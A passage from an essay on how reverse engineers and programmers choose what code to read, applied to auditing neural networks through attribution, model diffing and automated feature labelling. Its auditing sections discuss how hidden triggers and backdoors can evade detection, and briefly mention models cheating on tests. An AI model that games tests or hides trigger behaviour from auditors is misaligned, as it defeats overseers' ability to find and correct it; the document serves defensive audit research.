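The work fell into three phases: an overview, a scan of selected parts, and focused experiments. In the overview, the reverse engineer finds out roughly what the program does and which parts deserve attention, while reading very little code. Fifteen of the 16 participants listed the program's text strings and the library and system functions it calls, and seven ran the program to see what it did. One worked back from a pop-up, as in Yona's Photoshop example, by searching the code for the pop-up's text, hoping to find the licence check nearby.

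Next, the reverse engineer skims the selected functions for beacons. The participants used a wide range of them:

| Cue | Participants who used it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Calls to library and system functions | 15 |
| Text strings | 15 |
| Control-flow structures, such as a branch with many cases | 13 |
| Constants | 11 |
| Variable names | 11 |
| The compiler's choice of instructions | 8 |
| The function's place in the program's overall flow | 6 |
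| The types of a function's inputs and output | 5 |

The reverse engineers often combined several cues. One malware analyst saw the addresses of some well-known websites, then calls that open a connection, then a check that returned a nonzero value if a connection succeeded. The analyst concluded, without working through each line, that the function tested whether the computer was online.

When scanning raises a specific question, the reverse engineer runs a small experiment to answer it. Thirteen participants ran the program under chosen conditions, usually in a debugger. One suspected that some malware used Blowfish, a published encryption method, so they downloaded an open-source version, ran it and the malware on a file of zeros, and compared the results. The answers guide further scanning, and the reverse engineer repeats these last two phases until they have what they need.

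In a study by Votipka and colleagues, nine participants sometimes read code line by line, either because it was short and simple or because running the program would have taken too much setup. The researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way. Participants also stopped early when they could. One began reading a short function in a card-game program, saw that it counted from 0 to 51, realised that the numbers represented a deck of cards, and went back to the code that had called the function.

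Fourteen of the 16 participants relied on experience to decide where to look first, and all 16 used simple rules when experience did not help. One rule was to start with the largest function. Another was to avoid any function called from a hundred places, because it is probably an error check that the compiler added. One participant explained the habit of scanning by saying "it's really easy to get caught in the weeds".

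The interviews show what these people do, but not how well it works, because no two of them worked on the same problem under the same conditions. People repeating an old job may also leave out some dead ends. In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering*, Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020) also found three phases when they watched eight newly trained people and one expert analyse a chip design. But in *A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security*, Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad asked experienced analysts to find a vulnerability in a small binary and saw little standard order in their work.

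Votipka and colleagues drew five guidelines for people who design tools:

| Guideline | Basis in the interviews | Closest tools at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Match the tool to the three phases | Analysts had to combine the results of separate tools themselves | IDA Pro, Binary Ninja and Radare2 let users combine analyses, but developers had no model of the work to guide them |
| Show inputs and results beside the code | All 16 chose tools that link results to particular lines | Lighthouse highlights the code that ran, but does not accept inputs there |
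| Move data between static and dynamic views | 14 copied details from one to the other by hand | None known for complex analyses |
| Let the analyst choose the method | Five weighed the convenience of an approximation against its errors | Hex-Rays offers decompiled code or the exact instructions |
| Help the analyst make code readable | 14 renamed variables and 14 took notes | DREAM++ improves decompiled code by fixed rules |

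They had not tested the guidelines. The one about static and dynamic views seems especially relevant to networks, because a feature's label summarises its behaviour on past inputs, while an auditor usually wants to know what the feature is doing on the current input.

### What fast solvers skipped

*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) measured what people read instead of asking them. The researchers recorded 72 people for a total of 272 hours as they worked on two small binaries, compiled from 146 and 207 lines of C. The task was to find an input that made each program print a success message. The first program was a server that printed the message after three connections. The second handled lists of numbers and printed it if the user chose the right option and entered a sorted list of at least four numbers. Both programs also contained functions unrelated to the solution.

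Participants worked in a web page resembling an ordinary reverse-engineering tool. It showed the code in basic blocks (runs of instructions with no branches in the middle) and blurred every block except the one under the mouse pointer. This let the researchers record how long each person looked at each block.

The researchers counted participants as experts if they finished within 172 minutes, the time taken by the slowest participant who claimed to reverse binaries "often" or "usually". This produced 33 experts and 39 novices.

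| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for both programs | 92 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Range of times | 24 to 172 minutes | 178 to 941 minutes |
| Blocks never opened, out of 155 (median) | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks dismissed after a single look of under two seconds | about 22% | 7% |
| Visits to blocks, including repeats (average) | 1,368 | 4,326 |
| Share of time on irrelevant functions, first program | 13.1% | 12.5% |
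| Share of time on irrelevant functions, second program | 8.3% | 8.6% |

Speed defined the groups, so the difference in times is expected, and the other rows mainly compare fast people with slow ones. In those rows, fast solvers read less, but skipping did not necessarily make them fast. One expert skipped 45 blocks and finished in 29 minutes, while another skipped only three and still finished in 81 minutes.

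The last two rows surprised Mantovani and colleagues, who had expected experts to spend a smaller share of their time on irrelevant functions than novices. They suggest that novices were so slow on the difficult parts that their time on irrelevant functions looked small by comparison. Novices spent about four times as long as experts on irrelevant functions, but also nearly four times as long on everything else. On the second program, skipping every irrelevant function would have saved a typical novice about 18 of 210 minutes, so most of the experts' advantage must have come from understanding the relevant code faster.

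This is partly because the programs were so small. Of the 155 blocks, 94 lay on the path to the solution, so even a perfect reader could have skipped only 61. In a network, nearly everything is irrelevant to any one question, so choosing what to read matters far more.

Some people started at the beginning of the program and followed its calls, while others worked backwards from the success message. Some followed each chain of calls to its end, while others looked at several functions on one level before going deeper. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on solution time, although some of the groups were small enough for the test to miss a moderate effect. A few novices went through the functions one after another, but no expert did.

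At a branch, both experts and novices went first to the block that was closer on the screen in 87% to 88% of cases. If auditors behave similarly, the order in which a tool lists features will partly determine which ones they read.

### Whether an overview is worth the time

Earlier studies of source code found that programmers typically look through about 70% of a program in the first 30% of their time. Only 36% of the experts in *RE-Mind* did this, compared with 69% of the novices. The five fastest experts on the second program moved through it steadily instead of surveying it first, and finished after opening 60% to 80% of the blocks. The five slowest opened 80% to 100%.

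The professionals all described looking for an overview first, which can fit with this result because the two studies measured different things. Mantovani and colleagues looked for people who opened most of the code early on. The professionals' overview consisted mainly of lists of strings and function calls. A tool produces these lists in seconds, and they save the professionals from opening most of the code.

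The experiment also made that kind of overview harder, because the researchers had switched off the list of strings and participants could not run the programs. Participants could still see strings within the code and a list of imported functions, which may have been enough for programs of this size. Five of the professionals likewise said they sometimes skipped the overview and went straight to the main function when it was clear where the important behaviour started.

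An overview is worth doing when it takes less time than the reading it saves. An overview of 155 blocks can save little reading. Mantovani and colleagues expect initial surveys to be more common with larger programs. For a network, the equivalent would be a quick first pass, such as running the model on varied prompts and listing the features that respond most strongly.

### Reading everything or only what seems relevant

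The best-known argument against skipping comes from *Mental models and software maintenance* (Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues, 1987). The researchers videotaped experienced programmers adding to a program that managed personnel records. Some used a "systematic" strategy, tracing how data moved through the whole program before changing anything. Others worked "as needed", studying only the parts they expected to change. The systematic readers made successful changes, while the as-needed readers failed because they did not notice how separate parts of the program affected each other.

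That program was only about 200 lines long, according to *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems* (Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas). In *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, Koenemann and Robertson (1991) gave 12 experienced programmers a 636-line program, and none of them read it systematically. On average they opened a fifth of the procedures, which contained less than a third of the code. They generally did well but again missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson think most of these would have become obvious if the programmers had been able to run the changed program.

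Not all of this skipping was deliberate. Judging by what they had looked at, the programmers had not come across the names of 24% of the procedures. This is different from dismissing a block after a glance, because a reader can't decide whether something matters without knowing it exists.

Karahasanović and colleagues compared the two strategies on a 3,600-line library system. Of the 22 students who tried to understand the system before changing it, 73% completed both tasks correctly, compared with 50% of the 16 who started changing it immediately. Median times were similar, at 112 and 107 minutes. The students chose their own strategies, and with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. The first group also included students who read the documentation or ran the program, so the result supports getting an overview more than reading everything.

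Nobody can read all of a program the size of jEdit, a text editor with 65,000 lines of code. For *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code* (2004), Robillard, Coelho and Murphy asked five developers to change how jEdit automatically saves files. Two produced good solutions in about half the time allowed. They searched for answers to specific questions, followed references from one piece of code to another, and wrote a detailed plan. Two others relied more on scrolling and guesswork, and failed. One of them scrolled to the method they needed and paused with "Autosave" on the screen, but gave no sign of noticing it. The researchers suggest that this was inattention blindness, the failure to see something in plain view because you are not looking for it.

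This study had only five developers, so it is more a set of case studies than a test, but it shows a weakness in reading widely without a question in mind. Reading systematically helped the programmers in the 1987 study because they were tracing how data moved. Merely scrolling through all the code may help much less.

How much to read also depends on the job. Singer and Lethbridge, in *Just-in-time-comprehension vs. the Full-coverage strategy*, followed one engineer at a telecommunications company for two years. When fixing faults, the engineer read only the code involved and soon forgot it. When adding a feature, the engineer tried to understand how the whole system worked together, because a new feature could clash with an existing one. An auditor explaining one strange answer is in a similar position to the engineer fixing a fault. Certifying that a model has no hidden behaviour is more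 like adding a feature, because the conclusion depends on parts the auditor has not read.

### Narrowing features by attribution

Attribution estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output, so that a researcher can read the most important features and skip the rest. The researcher first runs the model on one input and picks a number to explain. After the words "The capital of France is", for example, this could be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Most features are inactive on any given input, which removes them from consideration. A common way to score the remaining ones is

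contribution ≈ activation × gradient

where the gradient is the amount by which the chosen number would change if the feature's activation rose by one unit.

If a feature for France has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.5, its estimated contribution is the product of the two, 1.5. A feature for the start of a sentence might have an activation of 8 but a gradient of only 0.01, which gives an estimated contribution of 0.08. The researcher would read the first and skip the second. Attribution graphs extend this kind of scoring to the connections between features.

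The scores can be wrong because a gradient only describes the effect of a small change. If either of two features is enough to produce an answer, slightly weakening one may change very little, so both can get low scores although the model needs at least one of them. Researchers therefore check the features on the list by changing their activations and running the model again, a method called activation patching.

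Attribution also has to start from an output that someone wants to explain, much like working backwards from the success message in *RE-Mind*. Attribution helps an auditor who has already seen the model do something suspicious, but a model with a hidden trigger may never do anything suspicious during the audit.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Reverse engineers can also narrow the search by looking at what has changed. One professional in Votipka and colleagues' study used a program's history of recent changes to decide where to look. Another read a few new checks line by line because developers had added them after Google's security researchers found flaws in that part of the system.

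*Preflight* (2026) describes a tool that applies this idea to software packages. Harmless programs often use the network, write files and start other programs, so these abilities alone reveal little. The tool runs the new version and an older one in the way that a given application would use them, and records what each does. It then calculates

new behaviour = what the new version does − what the old version does

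where the minus sign means removing everything that appears in both sets. If a package that formats dates suddenly reads passwords, the analyst has a good place to start.

The counterpart for networks is model diffing, which finds internal differences between two models. Usually one is a base model and the other is a fine-tuned version, the same model after further training on new data. Listing the changed weights doesn't help, because training can change very many of them slightly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) notes that fine-tuned models stay remarkably close to their originals in their weights.

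*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) builds on methods that need no knowledge of the training data or of any hidden trigger. One, Watch the Weights, subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones in each layer and finds the few directions in which they changed most. Another, the Activation Difference Lens, runs the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated generic text, averages the difference between their activations over the first few tokens, and translates it into a ranked list of words. Researchers can also add this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what it learned and see what it writes.

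The words can point to the subject of the fine-tuning even when the input text does not, which makes the method attractive for audits. But the models in these tests had usually learned one narrow thing. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the Activation Difference Lens's own developers argue such models are unrealistically easy to detect and make poor test cases for auditing. It is also hard to say whether the Activation Difference Lens is better than Watch the Weights. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, researchers tested Watch the Weights on flagging individual inputs that set off a hidden trigger, but graded the Activation Difference Lens on descriptions of whole models without triggers.

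A more detailed approach uses a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns from two models at once. For each input, a feature has a single strength *f* but two directions, *d* in the base model and *d*′ in the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder tries to reproduce both models' activations by adding up its features:

base activations ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

fine-tuned activations ≈ *f*₁*d*₁′ + *f*₂*d*₂′ + …

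To find what the fine-tuning added, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions:

length of *d*′ ÷ (length of *d* + length of *d*′)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. A value near 1 means the feature is almost absent from the base model, so the auditor should read it first. A value near 0 suggests that fine-tuning removed the feature.

*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) used this approach to predict the side effects of fine-tuning and of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. The crosscoder was trained on about 200 million tokens of text unrelated to the fine-tuning or unlearning, and a language model described the features that differed. The paper found signs that the further training had suppressed or removed features of the base model, which an auditor looking only for new features would miss.

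Crosscoders can also overlook additions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that training favours features both models share, because each one helps to reproduce two sets of activations instead of one. The paper introduces a version that reserves some features for each model, so that researchers can compare models with different designs. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) addresses narrow fine-tuning, where the differences are too small for earlier crosscoders to recover.

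The opposite error also occurs, because fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction without changing what it stands for, and the feature may then appear new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that features that seem to belong to only one model are hypotheses that need further testing. Comparing two compiled programs presents a similar problem, because a new compiler can rearrange code without changing what it does.

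Two models can be compared without looking inside them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method that gives both models the same prompts and has a language model summarise how their answers differ. The method matched one based on sparse autoencoders on many measures and found more abstract differences in behaviour. This helps auditors who can't get the weights, although the method will miss a hidden trigger that none of the prompts contains.

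### When the auditor does not know what to look for

Most of the evidence for skipping comes from people with a definite target. Mantovani and colleagues' participants were looking for a way to reach one message, and Koenemann and Robertson's programmers had a particular change to make. An auditor searching for unknown misbehaviour has no such target to judge a feature against. A feature that seems irrelevant to deception could be part of a hidden trigger, so the auditor can't tell whether it is safe to skip.

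This is a serious objection, but reading without selecting anything is not a practical alternative. Suppose ten features out of a million take part in some hidden behaviour. At one feature a minute, an auditor who picks features at random gets through 2,400 in a working week. The chance of seeing at least one of the ten is

1 − (1 − 0.0024)¹⁰ ≈ 2.4%

To have an even chance of reaching the right feature, the auditor would have to read about 67,000 features, which would take 28 weeks. The auditor could also reach that feature and overlook it, as the developer overlooked "Autosave".

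Malware analysts face a milder form of the same difficulty, since they often start without knowing what a file does. Votipka and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that these analysts worked much like people looking for vulnerabilities. Both groups know from experience which kinds of function matter. One participant had a prioritised list of the system functions that iPhone developers often misuse and went through it for each new app.

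Such lists work for software because a program normally has to call the operating system to open a file or send data, and analysts know those calls. A language model, however, produces harmless and harmful text through the same final step. An auditor could still list suspicious features, such as those whose labels mention secrecy or deception, but the list would depend on accurate labels and cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of.

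Comparing versions shows an auditor where to look, even if the auditor can't guess what the misbehaviour will be. *Hodoscope* (2026) uses the same principle to monitor AI agents. It summarises each action, places similar actions close together on a map, and shows where one group of agents acts differently from another. People then decide whether the difference is a problem. The rationale is that misbehaviour tends to be unevenly distributed. For example, models from OpenAI's o3 onwards found much more sophisticated ways to cheat on tests than weaker models had.

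The method fails when both groups misbehave in the same way. Model diffing has the same weakness if the earlier version already had the hidden behaviour. It also helps less when the training between two versions was broad, because an undesirable change may be buried among thousands of harmless ones. An outside auditor may not have the earlier version.

Results from realistic exercises are mixed. *Diff Mining* describes a competition in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases in the system that had scored a model's answers during training. Some teams failed after tens of hours of work. In another exercise, auditors classified only one of five models correctly.

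The objection therefore limits what an auditor can conclude more than how they should search. Finding a hidden behaviour is just as informative if the auditor skipped most of the model, but finding nothing reveals little about the parts they skipped. When *Preflight* has no earlier version to compare with, it reports what the package does without claiming which behaviour is new. An auditor who has only the finished model could similarly report what it does, and list what they left unread and why.

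## Names for variables and labels for features

Auditors pick features from a list by their labels, short descriptions that serve the same purpose as variable names. In experiments on code, researchers have found that good names save readers work and bad ones can mislead them. A network's features have no original names, so a person or a program has to make them up.

### Words, abbreviations and single letters

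In *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues (2007) tested 128 people, from students to professionals with more than forty years' experience, on twelve functions of 8 to 36 lines. Six were textbook algorithms and six came from real software. The researchers removed the comments and the functions' names, then made three versions of each function with different variable names. In a function that finds prime numbers, one variable was `isPrimeNumber`, `isPriNum` or `pn`, depending on the version. Participants read a function for a minute or two and then described its purpose from memory. Two of the researchers rated the descriptions.

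| | Single letters | Abbreviations | Full words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the description (out of 5) | 3.10 | 3.72 | 3.91 |
| Participants' confidence in it (out of 5) | 3.07 | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| Variable names recognised afterwards | 72% | 81% | 81% |

Single letters were clearly worse on all three measures, while full words and abbreviations did not differ significantly. Names significantly affected the descriptions of only three of the twelve functions. People described quicksort, a famous sorting method, just as well with single-letter names, apparently because the structure of the code was enough of a beacon. Names therefore seem to matter most when a reader does not recognise the pattern, which is the usual situation in a network.

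A later online experiment tested whether names help people find mistakes. Each of 72 professional C# developers looked for one mistake in each of six 15-line functions. Three functions had a logical mistake, and the other three had a syntax error such as a missing bracket. The typical developer found logical mistakes 21% faster with full words as names than with single letters, and 13% faster than with abbreviations. The choice of names made no measurable difference to finding syntax errors, because people can see that a bracket is missing without knowing what a variable stands for.

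The developers could see only seven lines at a time, and a comment at the top explained what each variable meant. Those reading code with single-letter names scrolled back to the comment more often. So a good name helps partly because the reader does not have to remember what the variable means.

The two experiments gave different results for abbreviations, which were nearly as good as words in the first and no better than single letters in the second. This may be because the researchers made the abbreviations differently. Lawrie and colleagues mostly used conventional ones, such as `len` for "length". In the second experiment, a program shortened most of the words, turning `request` into `rqs`, for example. An abbreviation probably helps only readers who can expand it without effort.

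### Real names that misled their readers

In both experiments, the researchers made sure the full names were meaningful, but names in real software are less reliable. Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, took six methods (functions that belong to a class) from popular open-source Java libraries, hid the methods' own names, and asked nine professional developers what each method did. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while the others began with single letters and got the real names in two stages.

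| Method | What it does | Original names from the start | Single letters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | Reverses part of a list | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| `indexOfAny` | Finds the first of several pieces of text | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| `substringsBetween` | Extracts the text between two tags | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| `repeat` | Repeats a piece of text | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
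| `replaceChars` | Swaps several characters for others | 4.5–10 minutes, half the answers wrong | 8–12 minutes, all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | Shortens text by replacing its middle | One wrong answer, and one person gave up | Similar times, all correct |

The original names saved a significant amount of time in the first three methods but not in the other three. In `replaceChars`, the parameters `searchChars` and `replaceChars` hold two sets of characters, and the method replaces each character in one set with its partner in the other. Three of the four developers who saw these names from the start decided that the method searched for one string and replaced it with another, and only one of them changed their mind after reading the code more closely. In `abbreviateMiddle`, one variable holds a number but has a name that suggests a string, and the parameter `length` made participants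 ask "length of what?"

Wiedenbeck produced the same "false comprehension" with a misplaced swap, but here a name caused it. Avidan and Feitelson had not chosen the methods for their bad names and noticed the problem only during the experiment, so such names are probably common. These names were careless, but someone who wants to hide what a program does can choose misleading ones on purpose.

The study split its nine participants, all men from one company, into two tiny groups for each method. The developers who started with single letters also saw the misleading names eventually, but by then they had studied the code, which may be why the names misled them less.

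### Parameters, local variables and the choice of words

A method's parameters are the values it receives from outside, and its local variables hold intermediate results. Avidan and Feitelson revealed these two kinds of name in random order to compare them. Developers said the parameter names had helped more in 79% of cases. With `reverse`, half of the single-letter group saw the local names first, but all six explained the method correctly only after seeing the parameter names. Seeing the name `endIndexExclusive` also made them understand a "−1" in the code that they had overlooked or misread.

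Avidan and Feitelson suggest several reasons. Programmers may choose parameter names more carefully because other people rely on them. A reader can often work out what a local variable means from the line that computes it, but nothing inside the method shows where a parameter came from. Parameter names also give a reader a starting point for top-down reading.

The result may partly reflect the question, since asking what a method does favours the names closest to its purpose. Someone fixing a fault inside the method might need the local names more. In `substringsBetween`, the words "open" and "close" appeared in both kinds of name, and the developers needed only the kind they saw first.

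Even careful people rarely choose the same name for the same thing. Avidan and Feitelson cite an experiment by Furnas and colleagues, who asked people to name objects from several fields. In every case, the probability that two people preferred the same word was below 0.2. An auditor who searches a list of feature labels for "deception" will therefore miss a feature accurately labeled "misleading claims".

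### How a language model labels a feature

Nobody can label millions of features by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual alternative, which is to have one language model label the parts of another. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, and later researchers applied the method to the features that sparse autoencoders find.

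The first step is to collect inputs that activate the feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues ran their models on 10 million tokens of text and recorded when each feature was active.

Next, a language model writes a description of each feature. Paulo and colleagues showed the model forty extracts of 32 tokens per feature, with the active tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed. For one feature, the extracts included "return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The model's label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

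The last step is to score the label on new extracts. Bills and colleagues had a language model read the label and predict how active the neuron would be at each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) ÷ √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

where *a* is the real activation at a token, *p* is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average. Suppose the activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, and the predictions are 0, 0, 5 and 5. The model has found the right token but added a wrong one, and *r* is about 0.58. A perfect prediction would score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations would score about 0.

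This test is called simulation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version in which the labelling model sees five of the twenty extracts with the highest activations. The score comes from five other high-activation extracts and five random ones.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that need less. In detection, a language model reads the label and a whole extract, then decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the extract are marked, and the model decides whether those tokens fit the label. Using both tests reveals more than using either alone, because a label that gives the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

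By their estimates, writing labels for a million features would cost about $200, and scoring them would cost about $5,900 with detection or at least $36,000 with simulation. People's ratings of 81 of the labels had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also reports spending most of its budget on scoring, $45 of about $50 for 540 features.

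### Labelling methods in 2026

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes giving a labelling model texts from several levels of activation, including some where the feature is inactive. To test the label, a model uses it to guess which level each of 50 other texts came from. This checks whether the label predicts how active the feature is as well as whether it is active at all.

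Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, label features without using example texts. They add the feature's direction to the activations of a language model they trained to describe such directions in words. For features whose existing labels met a strict quality standard, their main version agreed with the existing label 56% of the time. Agreement fell to about 20% to 25% for features from a late layer. Meng and colleagues point out that these figures do not measure correctness, because the existing labels are themselves guesses from example texts. They also found that the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, vary a lot in reliability, so they trained only on labels that passed a quality check.

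In the method of Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, an AI agent tests a label and revises it, up to ten times. To test a label for what activates a feature, a language model writes texts that should activate it and similar texts that should not. If *A* is the share of the first group that activates the feature and *B* is the share of the second group that does not, the score is

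2*AB* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

A label that is too broad loses points on *B*. The agent scored 91.4% on 100 features of a small Google model, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. But it used about 760,000 tokens per feature, so it suits an auditor with a shortlist of features better than one who wants to label a whole model.

### Labels that fit only part of a feature

OpenAI reported in 2023 that most of GPT-4's labels for neurons scored poorly. But more than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, meaning that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour on the inputs that activated it most.

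*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these high-scoring labels in another way, treating each label as a claim that the neuron responds to everything the label covers and to nothing else. On average, the neuron responded to 64% of the words and phrases its label covered, and the label covered only half of the words and phrases the neuron responded to. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not Thursday, and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

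A bad label can get a good score because of how the test picks its examples. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half the label is wrong, but the test will show this only if "2001" turns up. It can't turn up among the five examples that activate the neuron most unless "2000" is there too, so exposing the mistake depends largely on the five random ones. If a share *q* of all extracts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

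1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ ≈ 5*q*

If one extract in a thousand contains it, the chance is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get full marks.

Paulo and colleagues found a similar weakness in labels written from only the highest-activation examples. They divided each feature's activations into ten levels and tested the labels on all of them. Labels from the top examples were concise and rarely matched text where the feature was inactive, but they often missed text where it was weakly active. Labels from a wider range of examples covered more of the activations, although some were too broad to be useful. If a feature is only weakly active during the behaviour an auditor is investigating, a narrow label may lead the auditor to conclude wrongly that the feature is irrelevant.

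A label also depends on the dataset that supplies the top examples, as Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which Chen (2026) cites in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. For instance, a feature's top examples might all concern court rulings in a collection of news, but be instructions in a collection of recipes. Someone who saw only one collection would write a label that fails on the other. Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of dataset made little difference to their scores overall, so this may be more of a problem for particular features than for typical ones.

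Some features never activate on the text used for labelling. In one large sparse autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues studied, 15% of the features were inactive throughout the 10 million tokens. With text closer to the model's training data, the share fell to 1%. A feature that responds only to a hidden trigger could easily be among the inactive ones, and it would then have no label.

### Scores that depend on the test

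A score can warn a reader about a bad label only if it stays roughly the same when someone repeats the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this with about 250 features in each of two models. They changed the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels, and the wording of the labels. For each change they calculated

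reliability = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within each feature)

A value near 1 means that features kept their own scores, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score changed about as much as if it had been replaced with another feature's score. The table lists the smaller model's result first.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
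| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The random draw had a very large effect, although it should not matter. With simulation or detection, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. This variation was not visible in the averages. In the smaller model, for example, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections.

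Low reliability does not always mean that the test is bad. A feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, and reliability is also low when the features in a sample are about equally easy to label. But the scores were also inconsistent between two general collections of web text, which is harder to explain without faulting the test.

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that detection is the most consistent test and that fuzzing is unreliable. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that fuzzing matched human ratings best. The two groups used different models and features, so both results could be correct, but an auditor should not rely on fuzzing alone.

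Chen found another problem with fuzzing, in scores stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software had cut the active extracts so that the token with the highest activation usually fell in the middle, and the marks nearly always included it. In the inactive extracts, the middle token almost never had a mark. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token had a mark was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive extracts. The language models that read the labels averaged 83.8%. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, but the rule would still have scored 88.0% if the marks in the inactive extracts had been placed at random.

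The language models probably did not use this clue, because they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also found no evidence that the clue changed which features scored best, although that test used only 49 features and one scoring model. Still, a rule that ignores the label can score higher than 83.8%, which makes that figure less impressive.

Chen's remedy is to cut extracts at random positions and repeat the test with labels from other features. On such extracts, predictions by a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation with the actual activations of 0.331 when it was given the right labels and 0.013 when it was given the wrong ones. The correlation of 0.331 is modest, but the gap shows that the right labels contained information.

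### What activates a feature and what it does

Most labels describe the inputs that activate a feature, but an auditor usually wants to know how the feature affects the output. Huang and colleagues tested whether labels that describe inputs also help explain effects on the output. In one task, the model had to complete "The capital of Canada is". For neurons whose labels mentioned locations, they replaced the activations with those from a prompt about a different country and checked whether the answer changed to that country's capital.

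On most tasks, with numbers the exception, neurons with relevant labels affected the answer no more than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had much more effect, so neurons that mattered existed, but the labels were a poor way to find them. This evidence comes from single neurons in an old model, and superposition makes single neurons hard to label.

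Features from sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, though. Paulo and colleagues report one that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. The features with poor input labels tended to be slightly easier to describe by their effects.

Liu and colleagues therefore give each feature one label for its inputs and another for its effects. To find the effects, they increase the feature's activation and see which tokens become more likely. For 215 of 250 features, both labels passed their tests. The two labels had the same meaning for only 29% of these features. For 64% they were different but related, and for 7% there was no clear connection. For example:

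| What activates the feature | What it makes more likely |
|---|---|
| Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| The word "alone" | "horrible", "cruel" |
| The word "progress" | British forms such as "whilst" |

Neuronpedia's label for the third of these features is about isolation and individualism, so someone trying to find out why a model wrote something cruel would have little reason to look at that feature.

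### When an explanation needs several labels

Errors add up when an explanation runs through several features, each affecting the next. Suppose each label is right with probability 0.8 and the errors are independent. The probability that all five labels in a chain are right is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

So about two in three explanations would contain at least one mistake, even though each label seems fairly trustworthy by itself. For all five labels to be right 90% of the time, each would have to be right about 98% of the time.

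The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model usually writes all the labels from the same text. If the errors always occurred together, 80% of chains would be entirely right, and the rest would be wrong in every label, perhaps consistently enough to make a plausible story. If no two errors ever occurred in the same chain, every chain would contain exactly one, so none would be entirely right. The 33% figure is therefore an illustration, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

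A chain also requires more than one fact about each feature, because the effect of one feature has to explain why the next is active. If each of five features has separate labels for its inputs and effects, all ten labels would be right only 11% of the time at the same accuracy. But if an auditor uses experiments to confirm or correct two labels in the original chain of five, the chance that the whole chain is right rises from 33% to 51%.

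### Practices for writing and reading labels

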